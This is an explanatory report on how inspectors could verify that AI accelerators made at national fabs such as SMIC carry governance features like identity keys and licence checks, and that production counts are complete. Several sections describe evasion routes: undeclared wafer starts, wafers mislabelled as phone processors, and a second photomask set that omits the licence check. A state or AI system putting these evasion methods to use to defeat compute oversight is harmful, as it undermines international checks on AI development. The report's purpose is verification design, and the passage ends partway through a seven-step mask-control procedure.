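# Verifying at the fab that domestically made AI chips carry agreed governance features

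## How an AI accelerator is made and what inspectors would have to confirm

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. It is sold as a package containing one or more dies, which are rectangles of patterned silicon, mounted together with their memory. The dies come from fabs, factories that make chips on round silicon wafers. Only a handful of companies run fabs that can print dense enough circuits for AI accelerators, so fabs are an attractive place to check whether states keep their promises about AI hardware.

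Suppose states promise that every accelerator made in their own factories will be counted and will carry certain governance features. These are functions in the chip that let others identify it or limit its use. Inspectors would have to confirm both at SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest contract chipmaker, or at another national fab. Export rules cannot replace these inspections, because a government can require features in the chips it sells abroad but not in the chips the buyer's country makes for itself.

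No state has accepted such a duty. There are proposals for the features and decades of inspection practice from nuclear and chemical arms control, but nobody has yet tried those inspection methods inside a working fab.

### Governance features

The simplest feature is a unique identity. The chip holds a secret key that no other chip has, and it proves its identity by signing a random number that a checker sends. With attestation, the chip also signs a statement about its own state, such as which firmware it is running, and an outsider can check the signature.

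Researchers have also proposed location checks. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if someone copies the chip's signing key to a machine close to the server.

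A licence check is more intrusive. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds an unexpired signed permit, and otherwise it slows down or stops. Other proposals would meter a chip's total computation, or cap the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips so that owners could not join thousands of chips into one training cluster.

All of these depend on the root of trust, a small circuit with a secret key on which the chip's other security functions rely. A feature therefore consists partly of circuitry that the factory prints into the silicon, partly of data such as the key, and partly of firmware loaded later. A die can contain a working licence check that a blown fuse has switched off. An inspector cannot see the whole feature at any single point in the chip's manufacture.

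### From layout to shipment

The example here is a hypothetical production line that starts 2,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across, and makes 400 mm² dies on them. Each accelerator contains two dies and four stacks of memory. The dies are about the size of those in Huawei's current product.

**Design.** Engineers at a chip design company describe the circuit in code, and software turns that into a layout, a file with the exact shapes for every layer of the chip. The designer holds this file, which takes only minutes to copy. The circuitry for a governance feature must already be in the layout, because the later steps only reproduce what the file contains.

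**Photomasks.** A mask shop, which may belong to the fab or to a separate firm, writes each layer of the layout onto a glass plate called a photomask. A full set for one design has dozens of plates. The fab stores and reuses them, so one set can print many thousands of wafers. Anyone with a second set and a line that runs the same process can make the same chip.

**Wafer processing.** The fab puts a blank wafer into the line, which is called a wafer start. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of one mask onto it, etch or fill the exposed shapes, polish the surface and repeat the process for the next layer. Chinese fabs print their finest layers with immersion scanners, lithography machines that use deep-ultraviolet light, because export controls deny them the newer extreme-ultraviolet machines. They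 have to expose each of these layers several times to make the lines thin enough, and heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) notes that the repeated exposures add defects.

A wafer of this class spends roughly three months on the line, so the hypothetical fab has about 6,000 unfinished wafers on any given day. They travel in closed carriers, usually 25 to a carrier, and remain in the fab's custody throughout. For most of the three months, their circuits are incomplete and do not work.

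**Wafer test.** A finished wafer from the invented line has room for about 143 dies. The fab or a contract test house lowers a card of fine needles onto each die in turn, powers it and runs test patterns. This is the first time the circuit computes, and it does so only while the needles touch it. At the declared defect density of 0.20 fatal flaws per square centimetre, about 64 of the 143 dies work, a share called the yield. The tester can also write permanent data into the die, and many manufacturers give a chip its identity or first key at this step.

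**Dicing.** A saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies, often at a packaging company that has taken over the wafers from the fab. The good dies go on to assembly and the bad ones to scrap. Dies are much harder for an inspector to watch than wafers. A wafer is a fragile disc the size of a dinner plate that needs a clean carrier, whereas a die measures about two centimetres on a side and weighs about 0.7 grams at full wafer thickness. The invented line's good dies for a whole year, about 1.54 million, would weigh little more than a tonne. A loose die cannot run an AI model because it has no memory, power supply or connections, but it contains all the logic, and any competent packaging plant could finish it.

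**Advanced packaging.** The packaging company mounts the logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a memory maker has built elsewhere by piling memory dies on top of one another. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that carries only dense wiring. The research organisation Epoch AI gives two reasons for this design. The scanner cannot print a logic die much larger than about 850 mm², so a bigger processor has to consist of several dies wired together, and the memory needs thousands of very short connections to supply them with data fast enough. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large dies to eight HBM stacks. The invented line supplies enough good dies for about 771,000 packages a year, which use about 3.1 million memory stacks, and one package in ten fails in assembly.

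**Final test and shipment.** The packaging company or a test house runs each complete package at full speed and at high temperature, sorts the packages by performance and sets the last fuses. About 694,000 a year pass. These are finished accelerators, which can train and run models once they are mounted on a board with power, cooling and a host computer. They go to the design company or a server maker, and then to data centres.

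The design company usually owns the goods throughout production, while other firms hold them. The fab produces wafers, so an inspector who never leaves it can count wafers and perhaps dies, but will not see a working accelerator, and may not see the keys if another firm installs them. "Fab inspection" therefore has to include the test houses and packaging plants, wherever they are, or else inspectors have to hand the wafers over to those sites under seal.

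### Three claims, and why one does not carry the others

A state that says it is complying makes three separate claims:

1. The accelerators it makes carry the agreed features, in working order.
2. The count covers every accelerator made at the declared plants.
3. Nobody makes accelerators anywhere else on its territory.

Suppose inspectors of the invented production line confirm only the first claim. They draw a large sample from the 694,000 declared accelerators, cut some open, query the rest and find every feature present. Meanwhile, the fab has been starting 2,200 wafers a month instead of the declared 2,000. The extra 200 wafers a month yield about 69,400 accelerators a year, which the fab ships without declaring them. Because the inspectors sample only declared accelerators, a larger sample or a better microscope would not reveal the extra ones.

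Now suppose the inspectors follow every wafer from start to shipment and correctly count 694,000 accelerators a year, but check nothing else. The designer has ordered a second version of one photomask that leaves out the connection to the licence check, and the fab uses it on every tenth wafer. The state again gets 69,400 accelerators a year that nobody can restrain, although this time the inspectors have counted all of them.

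Even after confirming both claims, inspectors would still have to check for production elsewhere in the country. A second plant that starts 500 wafers a month, with the same design and yield, would make about 173,500 accelerators a year. That is a quarter of the declared output, and the first plant's records may contain no trace of it.

Inspectors can check the first claim by examining chips in a laboratory, and the second by keeping records backed by cameras and seals. To check the third, they need intelligence about scanners, power lines, suppliers and staff, because they cannot visit a building they do not know about.

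Evidence gathered for one claim can still show that another is false. If an accelerator found in a data centre has a valid identity that is missing from the fab's list, the count was wrong. An accelerator with no identity points to a fault in the first or third claim, and inspectors would have to find out which. This makes a reliable identity more useful for counting accelerators than the other features.

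The first claim also covers only the accelerator's condition when it ships. Inspectors at the factory can confirm that a feature works at that point, but other inspectors would have to check elsewhere whether an owner later disables it.

### Who makes these chips in China

SMIC is the main producer. Its most advanced process in mass production is N+3, which Epoch AI puts in the 7 nm class. ("7 nm" marks a generation of density and no longer refers to any measured length on the chip.) Demand far exceeds what SMIC can supply (Liang and Li, 2026, commentary, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

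The largest customer is Huawei, whose accelerators are called Ascend. Its leading model of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, its 2026 flagship, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, probably because small dies lose less to defects on an immature process. The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR, on Epoch AI's reading, probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead. An agreement that defined accelerators by their HBM would then miss the 950PR, which Epoch AI expects to make up about half of the 1.5 million Ascend units it estimates for 2026.

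Cambricon, a Beijing design company with its own line of accelerators, also relies on SMIC.

Hua Hong, the country's second-largest chip manufacturer, is also entering the field. It can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips at its Huali subsidiary and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. heise, citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, adds that Huawei took part in the work and that the accelerator designer Biren intends to use the line. Huawei reportedly also runs its own fabs, some of them in cooperation with SMIC. Little of this is official, so an inspectorate would have to start with a list of plants whose ownership, equipment and purpose outsiders know mainly from the press.

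heise also thinks it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's 7 nm process. If so, a layout drawn for one company might print at the other with modest changes, and a mask set that went missing from SMIC would have somewhere to go.

Two facts about Chinese production complicate the three claims. The first is that accelerators are made on the same lines as phone processors. SMIC has made Huawei's Kirin phone processors in its 7 nm-class processes since 2023, so inspectors can learn little about accelerator production from a fab's total wafer starts until they know which design is on which wafer. The two are easy to tell apart on a bare wafer, because phone processors are much smaller than accelerator dies and form a much finer grid, but hard to tell apart when the wafers are in a closed carrier labeled by the fab.

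An accelerator assembled in China also need not contain Chinese silicon. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's 910C contained logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026, but the problem is general, because dies from a warehouse or from abroad pass through no domestic fab. All three claims could therefore be true of a country's fabs while its packaging plants produced accelerators with dies that no fab inspector had seen. An agreement would have to specify whether "made" refers to the die or to the package.

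Domestic production also matters more as imports shrink. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy under licence, while they built up their own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Features that Washington might require in exported chips would therefore reach only a small part of China's computing power.

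### The diplomatic position

No agreement requires AI accelerators to have governance features or lets inspectors into a fab to check for them. The closest thing to a negotiation is the AI dialogue between China and the United States, which has so far covered other matters.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first exchange in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Commerce Ministry briefing reported in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

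The expected agenda did not include hardware. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account tied to Chinese state television, named three topics after conversations with people close to the talks: a common way to grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. On the US side, Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release.

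Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent described the most concrete commitment of the year's diplomacy, an oral understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance,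 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the US-China AI dialogue as due that month, so the Shenzhen summit had not replaced it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

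The two governments are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Before the summit, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Nothing announced since then suggests he was wrong, and a treaty that put foreign inspectors inside SMIC would require more of Beijing than anything now under discussion.

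## What the agreement must require a fab to declare

An inspector cannot check a promise to put governance features in AI chips until negotiators have settled which chips it covers, what the fab must report about them, and how large a discrepancy amounts to a violation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made a start on this in an appendix. His hypothetical treaty gives states three duties:

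- They ensure that cutting-edge AI chips on their territory always have certain design features, including a unique identifier.
- They tell an international body where those chips are, with specifications and identifiers, and also report the machines that make them.
- They keep data-centre chips in production plants, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

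Baker leaves open exactly which chips and machines these duties cover.

### Which chips count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. Purpose is a weak test, because a state could call its accelerator a graphics processor. The draft avoids this problem by regulating clusters with at least the computing power of 16 H100s (Nvidia accelerators from 2022). That works in a data centre, where inspectors can see how many chips are grouped together. A fab's operator does not know how buyers will group its chips, so fab declarations need a definition that applies to individual chips.

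**Performance** is the usual choice. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,824. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adopt the US export-control criteria, which are total performance, performance per unit of die area, and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres. They add that the US government has already had to revise the criteria.

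A performance limit encourages companies to sell chips that fall just short of it. In October 2023 the United States set one limit at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,285, so the company brought out a version for China, the 4090 D, with about a tenth of the processing cores switched off and a score of about 4,707. Both cards use the same die design, so an inspector looking at a wafer could not have known whether a die would end up above or below the limit. A limit on performance divided by die area catches small, fast chips that a buyer could combine, but a designer can lower that figure by leaving part of the die empty.

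**Die area** is easy to measure on a bare wafer. If the agreement covered only dies above 300 mm², the invented line could replace its two 400 mm² dies with four of 200 mm². At the declared defect density, about 67% of the smaller dies would work, against 45% of the larger ones. The fab would get about 50% more good silicon from each wafer, minus whatever is lost to the extra wiring between dies, so the designer would benefit from evading the limit. The limit would also cover large server processors and network switches that nobody meant to regulate.

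**Memory** separates today's accelerators from other chips quite well. Scher and colleagues point to large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But wafers at the fab don't have HBM attached yet, and an HBM test would probably miss the Ascend 950PR. Negotiators could instead set a threshold for memory bandwidth, whatever the type of memory, but designers would then aim just below that threshold too.

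Fixed numbers also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes the EU AI Act for setting a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for AI models when the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months. A fixed chip limit would gradually come to cover ordinary processors as they improve. The draft treaty lets its technical body change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. It has no such procedure for chip definitions, and either the United States or China could veto a change to them.

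### Presuming that a chip is covered

The agreement would be safer if it treated every logic chip from an advanced line as covered until its maker shows otherwise. The US Commerce Department took this approach in its Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, after TSMC dies were found in Huawei accelerators. Foundries (fabs that make chips for outside designers) and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm-class process or better is a restricted data-centre chip. They can rebut the presumption if the designer has the department's approval or authorisation. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Foundries also send the department quarterly reports on chips they make for designers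 that have authorisation but not yet full approval.

The companies estimate the transistor count by multiplying density by die area and adding up all the dies in the package, so splitting one die into several within a package doesn't lower the count. At an assumed 70 million transistors per square millimetre, the invented accelerator has 56 billion and is covered. A version with a single 400 mm² die would have 28 billion and could escape coverage, and a buyer could install twice as many to make up the difference. To prevent this, the agreement would need to set a lower limit than the American one or also require a check of the chip's circuits.

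The Commerce Department kept the rule when it announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. It has since revised its chip controls, so the rule's current wording may differ.

The rule is evidence that foundries and packagers can report on chips design by design, but it relies on attestations from companies that fear American penalties. Ansari observes that export controls depend on an ability to verify end users and detect diversion, which the controls do not provide. The problem is worse at a national fab, because the government collecting the reports may want them to be false. Inspectors there would need something to check each report against.

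### The declarations

A workable set of declarations for the invented line might look like this.

| Declaration | Contents | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Site and floor plans | Every building, room, exit and supply line | The building, satellite images |
| Tools | Type, serial number and position of each machine | The factory floor, suppliers' sales records |
| Products | Every design on the advanced process, with die size and purpose | Bare wafers, design files |
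| Mask sets | Identity, version and storage place of each plate | Plates in store, mask-shop orders |
| Wafer starts | Wafers started, finished and scrapped, by design | Purchases of blank wafers, machine logs |
| Stocks | Unfinished wafers, finished wafers, loose dies, packages | A physical count on a given day |
| Contractors | Test houses and packaging plants, with quantities sent and returned | The contractors' own declarations |

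The product list must cover every product made on the line, including phone processors. Otherwise the fab could record accelerator wafers under another product's name, and inspectors would have no reason to look at them.

The first declaration of stocks deserves particular care, because every later account starts from it. The 6,000 unfinished wafers on the invented line would become about 173,500 accelerators. A fab that left out one wafer in ten on the first day would have about 17,000 undeclared accelerators, even if it declared every wafer it started afterwards. Finished chips already in the country are even harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing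 them to particular companies, which is more than a year and a half of the invented line's output.

The fab should also declare failed dies. The invented line produces about 1.9 million of them a year, and the fab itself decides which ones have failed. Some would work well enough with the damaged part switched off. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, defective AI chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Applying this rule to dies would be laborious, but without it a fab could remove good dies by labelling them as scrap.

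Each finished accelerator also needs its own entry, which should record the identity that the chip can prove with its secret key. A printed serial number is not enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors compare serial numbers in data centres with those the owners reported. To illustrate how people can fake such inspections, it also describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Scher and Thiergart likewise consider basic serial numbers too weak against a determined opponent.

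Under the draft treaty, states would update their chip registers at least every 90 days, but the hypothetical line ships about 171,000 accelerators in that time. So a fab would have to make entries daily, in a form that it could not change afterwards. Baker suggests that data centres and stores hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that they cannot always claim that the chips an inspector asks for have just left. The same rule would suit a fab's finished wafers.

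### Checking the building against its plans

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's declared design with what its operator has built, and they repeat the comparison when the plant changes. They call this design information verification. Baker would use it at fabs to find secret rooms, together with searches for undeclared chip-making machines.

In a fab, inspectors could begin by measuring rooms and outer walls to check for missing floor space. They would then match every machine to the tool list and, on the floor below the clean room, trace the pipes and cables that bring each machine its power, cooling water, gases and chemicals. A heavy cable, an exhaust duct or a branch of the overhead rail that carries wafers between machines would need an explanation if it led to no declared machine. These checks are easiest before production starts, when walls are open and the air does not yet have to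 stay clean. Scher and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, gives builders guidelines for plants that are easy to inspect. Fabs add and move machines all the time, so inspectors would have to return after each major change.

Inspectors can learn little from a correct tool list about how heavily the fab uses its tools. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on output. Suppose that each wafer on the invented line passes through an immersion scanner 60 times and that one scanner can handle 90,000 passes a month. The fab needs 120,000 passes a month for its 2,000 declared wafers, so it must own two scanners. Two scanners could process 3,000 wafers a month, so the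 fab could make 1,000 undeclared wafers a month, enough for about 347,000 accelerators a year. The bound would expose a fab that declared only a tiny fraction of its output, but it is far too loose to catch the violations that inspectors are likely to care about.

### How many missing accelerators matter

A detection goal states the smallest violation inspectors should catch, the probability of catching it, and the time they have to do so. The IAEA sets the smallest violation for plutonium at 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. There is no comparable quantity for AI chips, because a smaller cluster can complete the same training run given more time. Baker assumes that a serious violation requires running 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and he aims for a 90% chance of detection.

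To compare different goals, suppose the invented accelerator performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100, and that a training run uses 40% of this for 90 days. The last column below covers a different violation of the same size, in which declared accelerators lack a required feature. It gives the number of declared accelerators that inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of finding at least one without the feature.

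| Accelerators | Wafers needed | Share of yearly output | Training operations in 90 days | Accelerators to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.14% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 346 | 1.4% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| 100,000 | 3,458 | 14% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 15 |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Even the smallest group, a thousand missing accelerators, would pass that limit in about two months. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

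Leading companies use much larger clusters. Google trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that imply roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips for an early Gemini model. By 2025 the largest data centres held more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and companies have built bigger ones since. A hundred thousand of the invented accelerators would equal about 50,000 H100s, a large cluster but no longer one at the frontier.

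The fewer missing accelerators inspectors must be able to detect, the more intrusive the inspections must be. To detect 100,000, inspectors could probably rely on wafer records, regular stock counts and visits. To detect 10,000, they would have to count the good dies at wafer test. Calculating output from wafer starts and an estimated yield would be too imprecise, because an error of one percentage point in the yield changes the result by about 15,400 accelerators a year. To detect 1,000, they would have to follow every carrier and account for every die, with staff or cameras at each test house and packaging plant, because the missing chips would amount to only 35 wafers, which fit into two carriers.

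Of the three, 10,000 a year seems the most sensible goal to start with. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which is roughly equivalent to 10,000 of the invented accelerators. If the goal were 100,000, a state could fill ten such sites before the fab inspectors could be expected to notice, and could then use them together for a single training run. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford to split a run across 20 sites even if this raised the cost by 30%, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for a future in which splitting a run adds almost nothing to its cost.

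The goal has to apply to the country as a whole. If inspectors allowed each of five fabs to lose 10,000 accelerators, the state could collect 50,000. More generally, Baker writes that the margins for separate checks must not add up to more than the overall margin. Losses also add up over time, since a fab that diverted 9,000 accelerators a year would have diverted 45,000 after five years. Negotiators would also have to lower the goal as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years about 1,100 accelerators could do what 10,000 do today.

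An annual stocktake could be too slow for inspectors to act in time. A fab that starts 200 extra wafers a month, as in the earlier example, makes 10,000 extra accelerators in under eight weeks of output and could make 69,400 before the stocktake.

Baker argues that verification would cost about the same as nuclear inspection or less. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. He estimates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 AI chips a year, but he deliberately assumes a world with 2.5 billion of them. With Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million, his formula gives only about 470 to 4,700. Examining chips therefore looks affordable, but the calculation leaves out the larger expense at a fab, which would be the people and equipment needed to count what it makes.

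### What the published proposals say about fabs

Most of the detail in published plans concerns data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six track chip production in some form but only three include fab inspections. Those three are by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues, whose proposal is mostly about proving what data centres compute. A 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues tracks chip production but does not include fab inspections.

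The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the broadest scope. Its article on chip production covers memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. It would stop production at any plant that inspectors cannot track, which gives fabs a strong incentive to cooperate. But the article leaves the definition of a chip plant, the list of activities and all the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

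Scher and Thiergart describe the inspectors' work in more detail. Inspectors would check that a fab builds the agreed mechanisms into its chips, has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. They would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, while other experts would evaluate chip designs for hidden weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They do not explain how an audit would find a missing carrier of wafers.

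Wasil and colleagues also suggest examining a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production. That would test the circuits but not the keys or firmware. They discuss how a state might cheat in only one line, about concealing manufacturing capabilities.

In Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, which several of the others build on, inspectors pick identifiers at random from a register of chips, and the owner has to produce those chips. Inspectors can't pick a chip that the fab never entered in the register, but according to Baker, Shavit discusses only briefly how to verify the register itself.

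Koopmanschap and Barten are the most confident. They consider tracking each chip from the fab to a controlled data centre technically sufficient, and they argue that it works at any cluster size. Their reasoning depends on the industry being concentrated, since TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet scanners. A Chinese fab that uses immersion scanners and domestic packaging is outside that bottleneck. Tracking also works at every scale only if every chip is registered, which at a fab depends on how accurately inspectors can count.

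### Would Baker's system be highly reliable?

Baker's appendix remains the most detailed plan for a fab. He goes through the ways in which a state could obtain secret chips and matches each with methods of detection. Three of them concern production:

- **A declared fab under-reports its output.** Inspectors put measuring instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitor purchases of materials, and watch the exits.
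- **A declared fab hides extra machines.** Inspectors search for them, check the building against its plans, and again monitor purchases and exits.
- **The state builds a secret fab.** Intelligence agencies look for construction, inspectors monitor suppliers' sales, and they can demand access to suspicious sites.

The state could also divert finished chips from data centres, stores, transport or disposal plants, and Baker proposes methods to address each. He counts at least five layers of defence against secret chips and three against tampering. He therefore finds "good reasons to tentatively consider" the system highly reliable, meaning that some layers appear to offer at least a 90% chance of detection. He presents the system as a demonstration of feasibility, not a policy recommendation.

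One false label can defeat several of Baker's five layers at once. Suppose the invented fab records 200 accelerator wafers a month as phone processors. The instruments show the declared number of wafers, the purchases match, and the declared number of carriers leaves through the gate, so all three methods against under-reporting fail. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, five layers would have a 97% chance of catching it, but if only two remained, the chance would fall to 75%. At least two of the five layers also work only once the chips have reached a hidden data centre, so fab inspectors cannot count on them. Checking wafers against a declared list of products would fix much of this weakness, but Baker does not mention such a list.

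The three layers against tampering are random examination of chips, video surveillance and human sources. Cameras would not reveal the use of a photomask that leaves out the licence check, because the work would look normal. Inspectors would have to find an altered chip in their sample or hear about the mask from an employee.

Baker's list of sites also omits test houses and packaging plants. His 90% figure is a judgement, since nobody has tried these methods in a working fab. He supports it with the record of nuclear inspection, where the strongest systems have had no known major failure. But those systems faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and an earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared sites.

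If there is a product list and there are inspectors at the packaging plants, Baker's claim is plausible for 100,000 accelerators missing from a declared fab. For 10,000, its plausibility depends on whether inspectors can count dies accurately. For 1,000, or for a small batch made with an altered mask, his argument gives little reason to call the system highly reliable.

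## Checking the chip design and controlling its photomasks

Checking photomasks for alterations is easier than looking for signs of them in finished accelerators, because there are few masks and inspectors can examine only a small sample of the accelerators. The hypothetical production line uses about 80 masks to print all 24,000 wafers it starts in a year. If inspectors know that each mask matches a layout with the agreed features, and that the fab used no others, they know which circuits every accelerator contains.

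Proposals for AI agreements mention this check only briefly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that fab inspections could verify that a plant makes only authorised designs. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors may have to test a design many times during its development.

### How a layout becomes a set of masks

The software that turns a designer's code into a layout first makes a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It builds the gates from standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library that the fab supplies, then places the cells and routes the wires. The finished layout contains billions of flat shapes.

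The fab cannot print these shapes as they are. Its immersion scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which reached its physical limit at 40 nm lines with 40 nm gaps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*. The fab therefore splits its finest layers between several masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* reports that this splitting can also harm the chip's performance.

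The next step is optical proximity correction (OPC). Light blurs fine shapes, so a square corner on the mask prints round and a thin line prints too short. To compensate, software distorts the shapes on the mask and adds thin assist bars beside them. The bars help the neighbouring shape print evenly but don't print themselves (Silicon Semiconductor, *eBeam Initiative*).

The mask shop then splits the corrected shapes into rectangles that an electron beam can draw one at a time. A mask writer draws them on a quartz plate covered with a light-blocking film and a coating sensitive to the beam. With the most common type of writer, this took nearly 8.3 hours per mask on average, according to a 2018 industry survey in Semiconductor Digest. The shop etches the plate, uses an inspection machine to compare it with the pattern data, repairs small defects and stretches a clear membrane over it to keep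 dust off. The plate travels to the fab in a closed pod. At the fab, a scanner reads the plate's barcode, lines the plate up and projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size.

### Number, cost and makers

Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* gives an average of 76 masks per set for processes between 7 nm and just under 11 nm, as reported by mask makers in 2017. 3DTested's *New chip crunch looming?* reports that Nvidia's H100 takes 89. TSMC prints some of the H100's layers with extreme-ultraviolet masks, each of which can replace several immersion masks, so a Chinese chip of the same density made without them would probably need more than 89. Of the invented line's 80 masks, 60 go into the immersion scanners, one for each pass a wafer makes through them. The other 20 go into older scanners that print the coarser layers.

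In course slides from the University of California, Davis, Baas cites a 2016 estimate by AMD's chief technology officer of $8–10 million for a 7 nm mask set. That averages about $110,000 per mask, though the finest masks cost far more than the coarsest. Spread over the invented line's yearly output, a set would add about $13 to the cost of each accelerator. A second set for a secret batch of 10,000 would add about $900 to each, which is unlikely to deter a government that wants the chips. Commercial firms worry less about mask costs for leading-edge processors than for cheap chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*.

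SMIC has its own mask shop. In its 2018 results, it announced the first 14 nm masks made in China and claimed the country's most advanced mask capacity, so it probably makes its 7 nm masks too. Photronics, an American company, also has a mask plant in Xiamen, and the chipmaker Nexchip has been moving into mask production, according to DIGITIMES. These other shops may be unable to make the finest masks for an accelerator, but they could make the coarse ones.

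### The procedure

Inspectors could control the masks in seven steps:

1. The designer gives inspectors the circuit description and the layout. Experts confirm that the features are there, that the processor cannot run without them, and that the layout implements the description. Both sides sign the resulting reference layout.
2. The fab prepares the mask data. Before anyone writes a mask, software on a computer that the inspectors trust checks that the data derive from the reference layout. Some mask makers already pause at this point. Compugraphics' *Verifying Your Data* encourages customers to approve the processed data before the company starts making the mask.
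3. Inspectors compute a hash of each approved file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The largest files in the 2018 survey held 3.2 terabytes for one layer. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second would need just under an hour for such a file, and the inspectors could take the hash home while the file stayed in the mask shop.
4. The shop writes the mask from the approved file, and inspectors watch the inspection machine compare the plate with the data. Since the machine belongs to the shop, they can test it with a plate containing small errors that only they know about.
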